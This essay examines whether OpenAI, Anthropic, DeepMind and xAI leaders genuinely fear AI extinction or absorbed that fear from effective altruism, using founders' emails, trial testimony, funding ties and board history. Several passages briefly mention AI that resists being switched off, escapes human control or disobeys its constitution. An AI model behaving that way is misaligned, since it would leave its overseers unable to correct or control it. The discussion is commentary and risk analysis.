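On 25 May 2015, Altman told Musk he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

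A month later, Altman proposed that the new laboratory build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", because spreading the technology widely seemed safest. Safety would be "a first-class requirement". In unclear cases, five people would decide what was good for the world: Musk, Altman, Bill Gates, and the technology billionaires Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Musk answered, "Agree on all". That November, Altman planned a bylaw requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity, and he planned to mention the rule in researchers' contracts.

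Someone who took the danger seriously might plan these practical steps, and Altman was proposing them in private. But he was also thinking about publicity. In June he advised waiting to release a letter on regulation until the laboratory was under way, so that he could say that "now that we are doing this", he had been thinking about what constraints the world needed. He had already called for regulation on his blog that winter. That he held the view before the laboratory existed suggests it was sincere, but he planned to present it as if the laboratory had prompted it.

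The closest thing to an ExxonMobil-style gap between private and public statements concerns openness. On 2 January 2016, an unnamed correspondent warned Musk that open-sourcing AI, which Musk and his colleagues had been praising in interviews, might be dangerous, and linked to an essay by the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander. Sutskever summarised the worry for the others, explaining that if there was a very sudden, or "hard", takeoff, publishing everything could help an unscrupulous person build an unsafe AI first. He therefore expected OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to its goal. He thought it "totally OK to not share the science", though for now sharing was the right strategy "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied, "Yup".

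So the founders were praising openness in public while two of them privately agreed that it was temporary and partly a way to hire people. The gap had narrowed by March, when Brockman drafted a reply to a fact-checker at *Wired* saying that it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. The founders were also more worried about AI in private than their interviews suggested, which is the opposite of what people who suspect hype would predict. The exchange is also evidence about where ideas came from, because less than a month after OpenAI's launch, its founders were answering a rationalist's argument in the rationalists' own vocabulary.

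### Did Altman fit his language to Musk's fears?

Karen Hao, a journalist who wrote *Empire of AI* (2025), a critical history of OpenAI, argues that Altman adapted how he talked about AI to win over Musk, who was rich, famous and frightened of it. Her wider account of Altman makes this plausible. She told Democracy Now! that Google already employed many of the best researchers and Altman couldn't outspend it, so he "identified a mission" that would attract talent and public goodwill. In her book's chapter *Gods and Demons*, she describes how alarmed Amodei was by Altman's "apparent compulsion to always tell people what they wanted to hear".

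However, Altman had published his fears about three months before he proposed the laboratory to Musk. Alexander (2026) argues more generally, in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, that the leaders who now warn about AI were giving the same warnings before they had AI companies. This timing weakens Hao's argument but doesn't refute it, because Musk had been warning people about AI since 2014 and Altman could have written the posts with him in mind. In June 2015 Altman also mentioned "the regulation letter" without explaining what it was, so the two had evidently discussed the subject before.

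The difference in audience is a better test. If Altman had exaggerated his fear to please Musk, he should sound more fearful in his emails to Musk than in his public writing, but he sounds less fearful. His blog posts warned of extinction, which the May and June emails don't mention. Those emails are about beating Google, setting up a nonprofit and choosing who would be in charge. Musk already believed AI was dangerous, so Altman may not have bothered to repeat it. The emails do fit a more limited version of Hao's argument quite well, since Altman began with Google, which Musk was worried about.

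Later events also count against the idea that Altman invented the fear to impress Musk. Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. When Altman signed the statement on extinction in 2023, the two were rivals and he didn't need Musk's approval, though he could have been trying to impress other people by then. Hao's view is compatible with the fear being real. In its introduction to an interview with her, Big Think grants that OpenAI's mission may have reflected a genuine fear but holds that it worked as marketing.

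### The argument over who would control AGI

In the summer of 2017, Musk and the other founders agreed that OpenAI would need a for-profit company to raise enough money. Musk wanted more than half the shares. On 13 September he wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would "change quickly" as the board grew. On a board of sixteen, he expected to have 25% of the influence.

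A week later, Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the plan gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he did not want this, but the negotiations had convinced them that control was extremely important to him. They wrote that one of OpenAI's goals was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". All of them feared that Hassabis might create one, so, they argued, it made no sense to build a company in which Musk could too.

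They also asked Altman, whose reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They criticised themselves for letting the prospect of financial returns within two or three years drive their decisions. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying.

This is the strongest evidence of sincerity in the emails. Sutskever and Brockman risked losing their largest donor, offended both of their most powerful partners and admitted to a motive that embarrassed them. They would have had little reason to do any of this if they were only pretending to worry about AGI. They did have some selfish reasons to resist Musk's terms. Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between with Musk, wrote in her August notes that Brockman leaned towards an equal split of the shares. But in the same notes she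 described an "ironclad agreement" against any one person having absolute control of AGI as *the* non-negotiable demand.

The founders feared a person in control of AGI, not a machine that resisted being switched off. Musk had similarly written to Brockman in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Permanent tyranny counts as an existential risk too, but people feared tyrants long before Bostrom and Omohundro wrote about AI. The emails are therefore better evidence that the founders took AGI seriously than that they had accepted instrumental convergence.

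At the trial, Altman described Musk's wish for control more vividly, recalling that Musk had said something like "maybe I should pass it to my children", according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. This testimony deserves much less weight than the 2017 email, because Altman was recalling an opponent's words years later, in a case that threatened his company. Sutskever and Brockman sent their email to Musk himself, when he could still correct them.

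Even a private email written at the time can be meant to persuade its recipient. On 31 January 2018, Musk told the founders that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", and threatened to reduce his involvement to near zero. Brockman replied that evening with a long plan. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", he wrote, and he wanted OpenAI to put more effort into safety. He was writing to a donor who already had that fear and was about to leave, and he made the point under the heading "Moral high ground", which he called "our biggest tool". The email expresses in private the same fear that company leaders express in public, and Brockman may well have believed every word, but he had good reason to write it to Musk either way.

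### Brockman's journal and Hedley's presentation

Of the evidence in Musk's lawsuit, Brockman's private journal comes closest to writing not meant for an audience. In 2017 he wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Bloomberg's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, questioned him about the entry after Brockman disclosed that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion. In November 2017 he wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him" and "pretty morally bankrupt", according to TechCentral.ie. Brockman told the court that the entries were deeply personal but he was not ashamed of them. *Personal diary of OpenAI’s Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit* (Yuan, 2026) reports that he also testified that he had never promised Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit.

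The first entry fits what he and Sutskever had confessed in September, that the prospect of money was influencing them, and makes that confession more believable. The second could show conscience or temptation, and perhaps shows both. Neither is much evidence about whether he feared AI, because someone who thought it might kill everyone could easily also want a billion dollars.

The New Yorker's April 2026 investigation of Altman, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, describes Brockman's priorities in 2017, in a passage that Alexander quotes. That year Amodei, then at OpenAI, hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise on policy and ethics. In an early presentation to executives, Hedley explained how OpenAI might avert a "catastrophic" arms race, for example by building a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually coordinate with an international body resembling NATO.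 Hedley recalled that Brockman didn't understand how this would help OpenAI beat its competitors and kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?"

Amodei was discussing the problem in public at about the same time. In July 2017 he said on the *80,000 Hours* podcast that people at the existing laboratories thought safety was important, but he wondered whether newcomers would cooperate once they saw how powerful AI was. This matches the advice his recruit was giving executives in private.

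Brockman is harder to assess. Hedley remembers him repeatedly asking how to win, but a few months later Brockman emailed Musk that winning wouldn't matter if everyone died. He may have tailored the email to Musk, or changed his mind in between. Or he may have thought that OpenAI had to win to keep everyone safe, in which case he could have meant both. The exact words are uncertain, because Hedley was recalling a meeting from about nine years earlier and his colleague Amodei was often at odds with Brockman. The subject of the presentation is firmer evidence, and it shows that OpenAI's executives were hearing in private about a catastrophic race five years before ChatGPT.

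Farrow and Marantz also obtained memos about Altman by Sutskever and Amodei. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the reporters describing the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Both men later founded competing companies, but their complaint still matters for judging Altman's emails. If he tells each person what they want to hear, he will do so in private messages too, and the usual reason for trusting private messages over public ones hardly applies to him.

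### Musk, Page and "speciesism"

Musk began his own testimony with a different private conversation, one with Google co-founder Larry Page. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'", he told the jury on 28 April (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). According to the fuller account in Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Musk had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page supposedly said this would be fine as long as AI survived.

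The usual spelling is "speciesist". The philosopher Peter Singer, an inspiration for effective altruism, popularized the word in the 1970s to describe prejudice against other animals. So the only idea in Musk's story that draws on philosophy came from Page, who used it against him. Musk explained his own hopes and fears to the jurors by referring to *Star Trek* and *The Terminator*.

Accounts differ on when the quarrel happened. Musk testified that it was in 2015, and The New York Times places it at his birthday party that summer, where some of the more than 30 guests gathered to listen. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, dates it to 2013. Musk had replied "Agree on all" to Altman's plan for the laboratory four days before his birthday on 28 June. If the quarrel took place at the party, it may have made Musk more determined, but it can't have given Altman the idea. The 2013 date would fit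 better with the story that the quarrel led to the laboratory.

Musk told the story to the broadcaster Tucker Carlson in 2023, the year before he sued, which means he did not invent it for the trial. But he was already setting up xAI by then, so even the earlier version came from a competitor of Google and OpenAI.

Musk was less consistent about money. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that he testified that the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to profit from it. He later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company, and in 2017 he had sought a majority stake in a for-profit OpenAI. William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, implied that Musk worried more about safety when somebody else was in charge. The 2017 emails are consistent with that, although his 2016 email about DeepMind suggests that he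 was truly distressed.

### The email that neither side produced

Savitt argued that Musk was at least as interested in profiting from AGI as OpenAI's team was, but he did not attack Musk's concerns about AGI. The best-known exhibits do not show Musk, Altman or Brockman laughing at the idea of extinction. An email in which Musk did so would still have been very useful to Savitt, and a similar one from Altman or Brockman would have helped Musk show that they had deceived him from the start.

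The strength of this absence as evidence depends on how likely such an email was to turn up. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that if a founder was only pretending, there was a 40% chance that he would have written one and the other side would have used it in court. If he was sincere, suppose there was a 2% chance that a careless joke would have looked like one. The probability of finding nothing is then 60% if he was pretending and 98% if he was sincere, a ratio of 0.61. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that he was pretending would lower that to 38%.

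The change is modest because people who don't believe in a danger seldom write to their colleagues to say so. The calculation also covers only one company's founders, mostly between 2015 and 2018, before any of them had a product that a frightening reputation could help sell.

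## Shared funders, employers and households

In March 2017, Karnofsky headed a foundation that had just promised OpenAI $30 million. He lived with two OpenAI researchers, one of whom was Dario Amodei, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Ties like these gave ideas many chances to spread, and critics often cite them as proof that effective altruists taught AI leaders to fear extinction. But a tie between two people with the same belief doesn't show that either learned it from the other, because people also seek out friends, employers and investors who already agree with them, a tendency sociologists call homophily.

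Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 AI engineers fear that AI will cause human extinction. One company advertises its concern for safety and hires 50 people, 40 of whom already have this fear. Another hires 50 people at random, five of whom have it, and its managers then persuade 35 of the others. A visitor to either company would find that 80% of the staff were worried, although the first company had changed nobody's mind. To tell the two apart, the visitor would need to know what people thought before they joined.

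Dates can rule out a shared funder, employer or household as the source of a company leader's fear of AI, but they can't prove that it was the source. If the fear came first, the tie can't have caused it, though it may have strengthened it.

### DeepMind's first investors

In August 2010, Hassabis and Legg spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute. They hoped to meet Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal who helped fund the conference. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* (2021), Thiel later provided £1.4 million of DeepMind's first £2 million. Altman was referring to this funding when he credited Yudkowsky, in his 2023 tweet, with helping DeepMind get funded.

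Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also invested in DeepMind. He had become worried about AI in 2009 after reading Yudkowsky, and he has said he invests in AI companies partly so that they will listen to his concerns about safety. Yudkowsky's writings therefore influenced one of DeepMind's investors, whether or not they influenced its founders.

The company's later ties are looser. VentureBeat reported in July 2023 that Hassabis had spoken at effective altruism conferences and that the DeepMind researchers Rohin Shah and Sebastian Farquhar identified as effective altruists.

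### OpenAI's grant and its board seat

Karnofsky's foundation, Open Philanthropy, gave away much of the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It gave OpenAI $10 million a year for three years, not much less in total than Musk's $38 million. In return, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy (2017) said the case for the grant depended more on this partnership than on the money. It expected Karnofsky to visit about once a week and to press for research on alignment and future policy problems.

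The foundation was openly trying to influence a frontier developer, but it had also chosen OpenAI because the lab's leaders already seemed "highly value-aligned with us".

The two organisations had disagreed about openness. OpenAI at first stressed that it would distribute AI widely, which Open Philanthropy thought might be dangerous. By March 2017 Open Philanthropy was "no longer aware of any clear disagreements". The grant may not explain this change, because Sutskever and Musk had privately accepted fourteen months earlier that the openness was temporary. Their exchange was prompted by Scott Alexander's essay "Should AI Be Open?", which Open Philanthropy also listed among its sources for the grant. Both organisations had therefore read the essay, and it may have contributed more to their agreement than anything they said to each other.

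Karnofsky's effect on the board is hard to measure. An anonymous contributor to *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, an EA Forum discussion, recalls that Altman offered the seat quite casually and says it is "pretty tough" to establish what difference any one director makes. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, and Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined that year.

Influence also ran the other way. Open Philanthropy had concluded that OpenAI and DeepMind were the two organisations best placed to shape advanced AI, and it based this largely on the views of its technical advisers. Two of those advisers were Karnofsky's housemates, Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI. They may well have been right about OpenAI's importance, but they were hardly neutral judges of it. (The foundation disclosed these relationships at the end of its announcement.)

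### Anthropic's family and investors

Émile Torres, one of the two people who coined the term TESCREAL, writes in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026) that Amodei was "among the very first EAs". Torres is arguing against effective altruism, but Amodei did have early links to the movement. Years before he worked on AI, he wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog about how he had chosen a charity.

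That early link was about charity. Karnofsky, who ran GiveWell, couldn't have taught him to fear AI through it, because he didn't yet fear AI himself. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) recalls first hearing of the danger in 2007 and wondering why so few people with relevant expertise were worried. He guessed that they had good reasons not to be, and regarded AI risk as "a strange preoccupation of the EA community". He changed his mind as he got to know AI researchers, watched people react to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and heard about a safety conference in Puerto Rico in early 2015.

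Amodei may have influenced Karnofsky more than Karnofsky influenced him. Karnofsky had been puzzled that he couldn't find experts who were worried about AI risk, and Amodei, who moved into AI in about 2014, was one. This is a guess, since Karnofsky doesn't say which researchers persuaded him, but it fits the dates better than the idea that he persuaded Amodei.

The family and professional ties became closer after the Amodeis founded Anthropic in 2021. Karnofsky, by then married to Daniela Amodei, helped run Open Philanthropy until July 2023, according to Open Philanthropy's *Holden Karnofsky is leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*. For about two years, a leader of one of the largest funders of AI safety research was married to the president of an AI company. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reports that he joined Anthropic in January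 2025 to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of more powerful models.

Much of Anthropic's first money also came from people connected with effective altruism. The EA Forum's *Anthropic* page, on the movement's main discussion site, lists two early rounds of investment:

- Tallinn led a round of $124 million in 2021, in which Moskovitz also took part.
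- Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led a round of $580 million in 2022. Tallinn invested again.

FTX supplied $500 million, about 71% of the combined total. After FTX collapsed and a court convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, the exchange's administrators sold the stake for $884 million to repay customers, as Mathews and Goldman report.

Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of its directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as independent and "financially disinterested". The first five, named in 2023, included a former managing director of GiveWell, the interim head of a group of effective altruist charities, and Christiano. The trust could in principle give the movement's ideas lasting influence over the company, but its choices for the board have included Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix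 who is not known for concern about extinction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writes that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". He adds that the founders can overrule it if the employees agree.

### xAI's adviser

xAI's main tie is to Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the 2023 statement on extinction. VentureBeat reported that he became an adviser to Musk's company in the summer of 2023, and that over 90% of the Center's funding came via Open Philanthropy.

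Hendrycks says he was never an effective altruist, but he has also said that he became interested in AI safety through 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that MacAskill co-founded. This is good evidence that the movement influenced him, because someone who rejects the label has little reason to exaggerate the movement's influence. It doesn't show that the movement influenced Musk, who was warning about AI nine years before he brought in Hendrycks.

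Hendrycks's case also shows that a funder can't count on a grantee's loyalty. *Suicidal Compassion* (Hendrycks, September 2026) attacks utilitarians at AI companies, meaning people there who judge actions by the total well-being they produce. It accuses them of imagining a universe full of blissful AIs and of being willing to risk human extinction to get it.

### What the dates can separate

The table compares the start of each tie with what the leader had said or done before it.

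| Tie | When it began | Earlier evidence about the leader | What the order suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and DeepMind's investors | 2010 or soon after | Warned in 2008 that a superintelligent machine would have nearly absolute power | They already agreed |
| Altman and Open Philanthropy's grant | 2017 | Published his fear of extinction in 2015 | They already agreed |
| Amodei and Karnofsky's shared house | By March 2017 | Disputed MIRI's arguments in 2013, but was helping Altman write about the danger by 2015 | Unclear |
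| Amodei and Anthropic's investors | 2021 | Had worked on AI safety for at least five years | They already agreed |
| Musk and Hendrycks | 2023 | Warned about AI in 2014 | They already agreed |

Most of these ties began too late to explain where the fear of AI came from. Funding in particular nearly always came after the fear. Investors who worried about AI looked for companies whose founders shared the worry, and those founders had good reason to look for such investors.

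Earlier contact is harder to rule out. Legg could have read Yudkowsky online while writing his thesis. Altman showed Karnofsky a draft in 2015, two years before the grant, so they had already been in contact when the foundation judged that OpenAI shared its values. If someone picks up an idea from a loose acquaintance and later seeks out an investor who is committed to it, the contract and press release will record only the later tie.

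A tie can also sustain a belief it didn't create. If Amodei decided that AI posed no danger, he would be disagreeing with his sister, his brother-in-law and many of his colleagues. That wouldn't necessarily stop him, but changing his mind would be harder for him than for Nadella at Microsoft. Comparing dates can't reveal this kind of influence, because nothing visible happens when someone doesn't change their mind.

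### The philosophers on the payroll

The companies also employ philosophers. The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* names Amanda Askell at Anthropic, and Iason Gabriel and Henry Shevlin at Google DeepMind. Askell works on Claude's character, including how honest it should be and how it should treat people who disagree with it. She has close ties to effective altruism and was once married to MacAskill.

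Gabriel, by contrast, studies whose values an AI should follow when people disagree, and what an AI assistant owes to its user and to everyone else. In "Effective Altruism and Its Critics" (2017), he took seriously the complaint that the movement neglects justice and political change. Employing a philosopher is therefore weak evidence of which philosophy a company's leaders hold. These philosophers also joined after the companies' founders had begun talking about the danger, so they can't be the source of the founders' fear.

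The Week reports that some academics suspect such jobs are "ethics-washing", meaning that companies hire philosophers to look responsible. Altman has claimed that OpenAI employed "hundreds of moral philosophers" when it designed ChatGPT's rules, but nobody can check this without names. Job descriptions are more informative, because a philosopher who helps write the rules on which a company trains its model is more likely to affect the model's behaviour than one who gives talks.

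### Why Carlsmith joined Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith is the best-documented case of a philosopher going from the movement to a company. He worked at Open Philanthropy for almost seven years and wrote a long report there on whether AI might seek power at humanity's expense. According to Forethought's short profile *Joe Carlsmith*, he now works on Claude's constitution, which sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from the model.

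He explained his decision in November 2025. Carlsmith, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, puts the chance that technology like Anthropic's will destroy humanity's future in double digits. He thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone, and that a wiser world would not currently allow any company to build superintelligence. He joined anyway, for roughly these reasons:

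1. Companies at the frontier can do useful things that outsiders can't do as well, such as studying dangerous behaviour in the newest models and showing regulators what they find.
2. Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. When Carlsmith imagines the AI industry without Anthropic, he feels worse about it.
3. Even if Anthropic does more harm than good overall, his own job there could still do more good than harm.

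Carlsmith's argument depends heavily on its third step, because he admits that he is less sure of the second than he would like to be. Working for a harmful company is usually harmful, because an employee normally strengthens whatever the employer is doing. But Carlsmith thinks a particular job can do enough good to outweigh this harm, and that some safety researchers already have such jobs.

He also raises two objections to his own role. The first is that most of the danger may come from an AI that disobeys its constitution, which better wording would not prevent. He gives this some weight, but he also fears an AI that obeys badly chosen instructions, as the gods did when King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. The second is that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who work on AI safety, and he simply accepts that he is making this problem worse.

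One commenter on the EA Forum wrote that Carlsmith's essay, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, read as a full justification for *not* working at Anthropic. Another replied that Carlsmith just judged the objections to be weaker than his critic did, which seems fair. A commenter on the LessWrong copy objected that someone who helps to evaluate Claude shouldn't lose a fortune if he concludes that it is unsafe. Carlsmith had promised to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave or to see his shares fall. This would protect him from hardship, but he would still have a financial incentive to conclude that Claude is safe.

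He believed he was "substantially more worried" than Anthropic's typical leader or employee about AI that escapes human control. By his account, then, shared employment and shared funders had not given the company's leaders his level of concern. He also published most of his views before he joined, which leaves an unusually clear record that later readers could compare with what he writes as an employee to judge whether the company changed his mind.

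### What the movement gets from the companies

Carlsmith and Karnofsky are among many people who have moved into the companies. Hao's *Gods and Demons* describes how posts on effective altruist and AI safety forums encouraged readers to take jobs at OpenAI and DeepMind, where they could push for safety. Critics suspect that the companies encourage this for their own benefit. *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* argues that Anthropic's public statements about alignment attract effective altruists and rationalists, much as OpenAI's nonprofit status once did. If Samin is right, the leaders' statements both reflect what people at the companies believe and affect who joins them.

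The movement's money has shifted towards AI too. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) reports that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) made about $840 million in grants in 2025. Nearly $490 million (58%) went to long-term and existential risks, mostly AI, and about $150 million (18%) went to global health and development.

Jacobin argues that this breaks the movement's own rule of funding neglected problems, since investors now value Anthropic at around $1.5 trillion. But most investors are buying a share of future profits, and little of their money funds safety research. Jacobin's stronger point is that such research often makes AI more capable, and so more profitable. Training models on human feedback, for instance, began partly as safety work and helped make chatbots popular.

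In 2025 most of effective altruism's money didn't come from AI companies. Compact's *Misanthropic Altruism* counts $1.25 billion in grants from six grantmakers aligned with the movement. If Coefficient Giving is one of the six, it accounted for about two-thirds of the total, and its money came mainly from Facebook. But this is changing, because many of Anthropic's founders and employees plan to give away shares. In December 2025, EA Forum members were discussing whether to donate sooner because Anthropic's staff would soon be giving so much. By July 2026 they were sharing advice on raising money from those staff.

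### Is the movement too tied to the industry to oppose it?

In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (19 November 2026), Connor Williams argues that effective altruists have become too entangled with AI companies and too willing to let AI inherit the future, and he wants humanists to lead the opposition instead. Such entanglement could happen without anyone being corrupt. A charity that hopes for donations from Anthropic's employees has a reason not to campaign for a ban on what they make. Its staff may want to work at Anthropic one day, and their friends may work there already.

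Where Williams published this complicates his case a little. His attack on effective altruism appeared in *AI Frontiers*, a publication of the Center for AI Safety, which had relied heavily on effective altruist money.

Anthropic has also drawn plenty of opposition from people close to effective altruism. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a protest timed to Anthropic's public share sale, declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Its signatories include Soares of MIRI, which has received grants from Open Philanthropy, and Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute. Guillaume Verdon, a founder of the accelerationist movement, also signed, so not all the signatories were motivated by fear of extinction. The highest-scoring post in the EA Forum's list about Anthropic accuses the company of not being candid about its ties to effective altruism.

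These examples show that some people in or near the movement will oppose the company. They don't show that the groups that will depend on Anthropic's donors would oppose it, because MIRI took its grants from a different funder, and forum members lose nothing by voting for a critical post.

Karnofsky replies differently, arguing that there are useful things to do besides opposition. According to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he thinks humanity is handling the arrival of AGI about as badly as possible. But he believes a company can help by inventing cheap safety measures that its rivals might copy, trying out policies that governments could later require, and gathering data on what advanced AI can do. He works for Anthropic and is married to its president, so he has strong personal reasons to find this convincing.

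The argument could still be right, but it works best for measures that cost the company little. Carlsmith, who makes a similar case, says he is wary of any plan that relies on Anthropic acting at a crippling cost to its business. If Anthropic refused to act at that cost, outsiders would have to pressure it, and by then some of the groups best informed about the danger may depend on its employees' donations. Whether those groups support binding limits on AI that Anthropic opposes will be a good test of Williams's argument.

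## When naming a movement becomes costly

Effective altruism's reputation suffered when FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that supplied most of Anthropic's early money, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. It suffered again in the OpenAI board crisis of November 2023, and in September 2026, when the Trump administration campaigned against the movement. These events made it more embarrassing for a company leader to be linked with effective altruists, but they had no bearing on the argument that a machine would resist being switched off. Leaders who believed that argument should therefore have kept making it, whether or not they kept the label, while those who had only been humouring the movement should have dropped both.

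Altman, Musk and Hassabis had never adopted the label, so they could not drop it. Anthropic is a better test because it had many ties to the movement.

### After FTX

Bankman-Fried had said he was getting rich so he could give the money away, a plan MacAskill had suggested to him when he was a student. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) calls him the movement's "standard bearer". When customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, FTX could not pay them, because billions of dollars had gone to Bankman-Fried's trading firm. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

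Beckstead, MacAskill and the rest of the team at FTX's charitable fund resigned as the exchange was failing. MacAskill wrote that anyone who had committed fraud there had abandoned the principles of effective altruism. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) says the movement then faded "into the background" for a while. In 2023, The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman had called it an "incredibly flawed movement".

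But Altman signed the statement on extinction that same year, as did Amodei and Hassabis. Company leaders talked about the danger from AI far more in the six months after FTX collapsed than in the six months before. This is hard to explain if they had been relying on the movement's prestige, since the movement had just lost most of it.

The comparison has a serious flaw, because OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after the bankruptcy. Journalists and politicians wanted to know what AI might do, and leaders would have talked about it more whatever had happened to FTX. If the scandal made some of them more cautious, the excitement about ChatGPT would have hidden that effect.

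### The OpenAI board crisis

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it. Four of the six directors voted to remove him: Sutskever, Helen Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and McCauley had been a trustee of a group of effective altruist charities. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and Toner and McCauley lost their seats.

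Many people blamed effective altruism for Altman's removal. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, wrote in The Information that the directors' "religion" of effective altruism could have delayed the benefits of AI for the whole world. But the board could not have removed Altman without D'Angelo, who had no known ties to the movement. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman and was himself worried about extinction, wrote that the directors had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. OpenAI later commissioned a law firm to investigate and, in its summary of the findings, attributed the removal to a breakdown of trust. Toner and McCauley may still have cared more about Altman's candour because they thought he was building something dangerous, so the movement could have influenced their votes indirectly.

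The crisis made effective altruism look like a threat to anyone who held shares in an AI company, but OpenAI kept discussing extinction. On 18 December 2023, it published its *Preparedness Framework*, a set of rules for testing models for catastrophic risks, and specified that these included existential risk. OpenAI had probably drafted much of the framework before the crisis, but it had a month to remove the phrase.

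Altman's public writing did become more optimistic, but mostly in 2025. By then OpenAI was raising enormous sums and a new administration opposed strict regulation, so it is hard to attribute the change to the board crisis with confidence.

### Thiel's change of sides

A few days before the dismissal, Peter Thiel warned Altman over dinner in Los Angeles that Yudkowsky had "programmed half the people in your company" to believe in the danger. Keach Hagey describes the conversation in *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman.

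Thiel was one of the main early donors to Yudkowsky's institute, and in 2013 he gave the keynote speech at an effective altruism conference. By 2025 he was attacking the fears the institute had spread. In private lectures in San Francisco, which The Washington Post reported from recordings, he said a modern Antichrist would be a Luddite who wanted to stop all science, "someone like Greta [Thunberg] or Eliezer [Yudkowsky]". He told The New York Times that such a figure would take power by talking nonstop about existential risk and offering to regulate it away.

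Thiel may have changed his mind less than this suggests. He has complained for years that technology is advancing too slowly. In the 2000s, Yudkowsky's institute hoped to build a friendly superintelligence, which would have meant very fast progress. By 2023, Yudkowsky wanted governments to halt the research. Thiel could have wanted fast progress all along and turned against the institute when it stopped pursuing that. If so, his early donations are poor evidence that he ever shared its fear of extinction.

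He also has an existential fear of his own, a permanent world tyranny, which he thinks the fear of AI could help to create.

Thiel's remark at dinner is some evidence of influence, because he had known both Altman and Yudkowsky for years. But "half" was surely a figure of speech, and he was describing Altman's employees, not Altman.

### What Anthropic told WIRED

Steven Levy profiled Anthropic for *WIRED* on 28 March 2025 and asked about effective altruism. Daniela Amodei told him, "I'm not the expert on effective altruism. I don't identify with that terminology." It seemed to her "a bit of an outdated term". Askell said she had met effective altruists at the company, "but it's not a theme of the organization or anything". Levy noted in the same passage that Daniela Amodei's husband, Karnofsky, had co-founded one of the movement's best-known funders.

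Two days later, a pseudonymous member of the EA Forum replied with *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA* (burner2, 2025), a title borrowed from the OpenAI board's complaint about Altman. burner2 argued that Anthropic had strong ties to the movement through its founders' families, early investors and trustees, and that it was dishonest to suggest otherwise. burner2 didn't object to the Amodeis rejecting the label or expect Anthropic to call itself an effective altruist company, but thought they could simply have said that many people at Anthropic were motivated by the movement's principles.

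The main defence was that someone can have ties to a movement without belonging to it. One commenter noted that some of the ties were more than ten years old. Dario Amodei and Askell were among the first hundred people to sign the movement's pledge to give away 10% of their income, but the movement was very different then, and many early signatories no longer consider themselves part of it. Someone can also want to do as much good as possible without joining a community that meets to discuss it.

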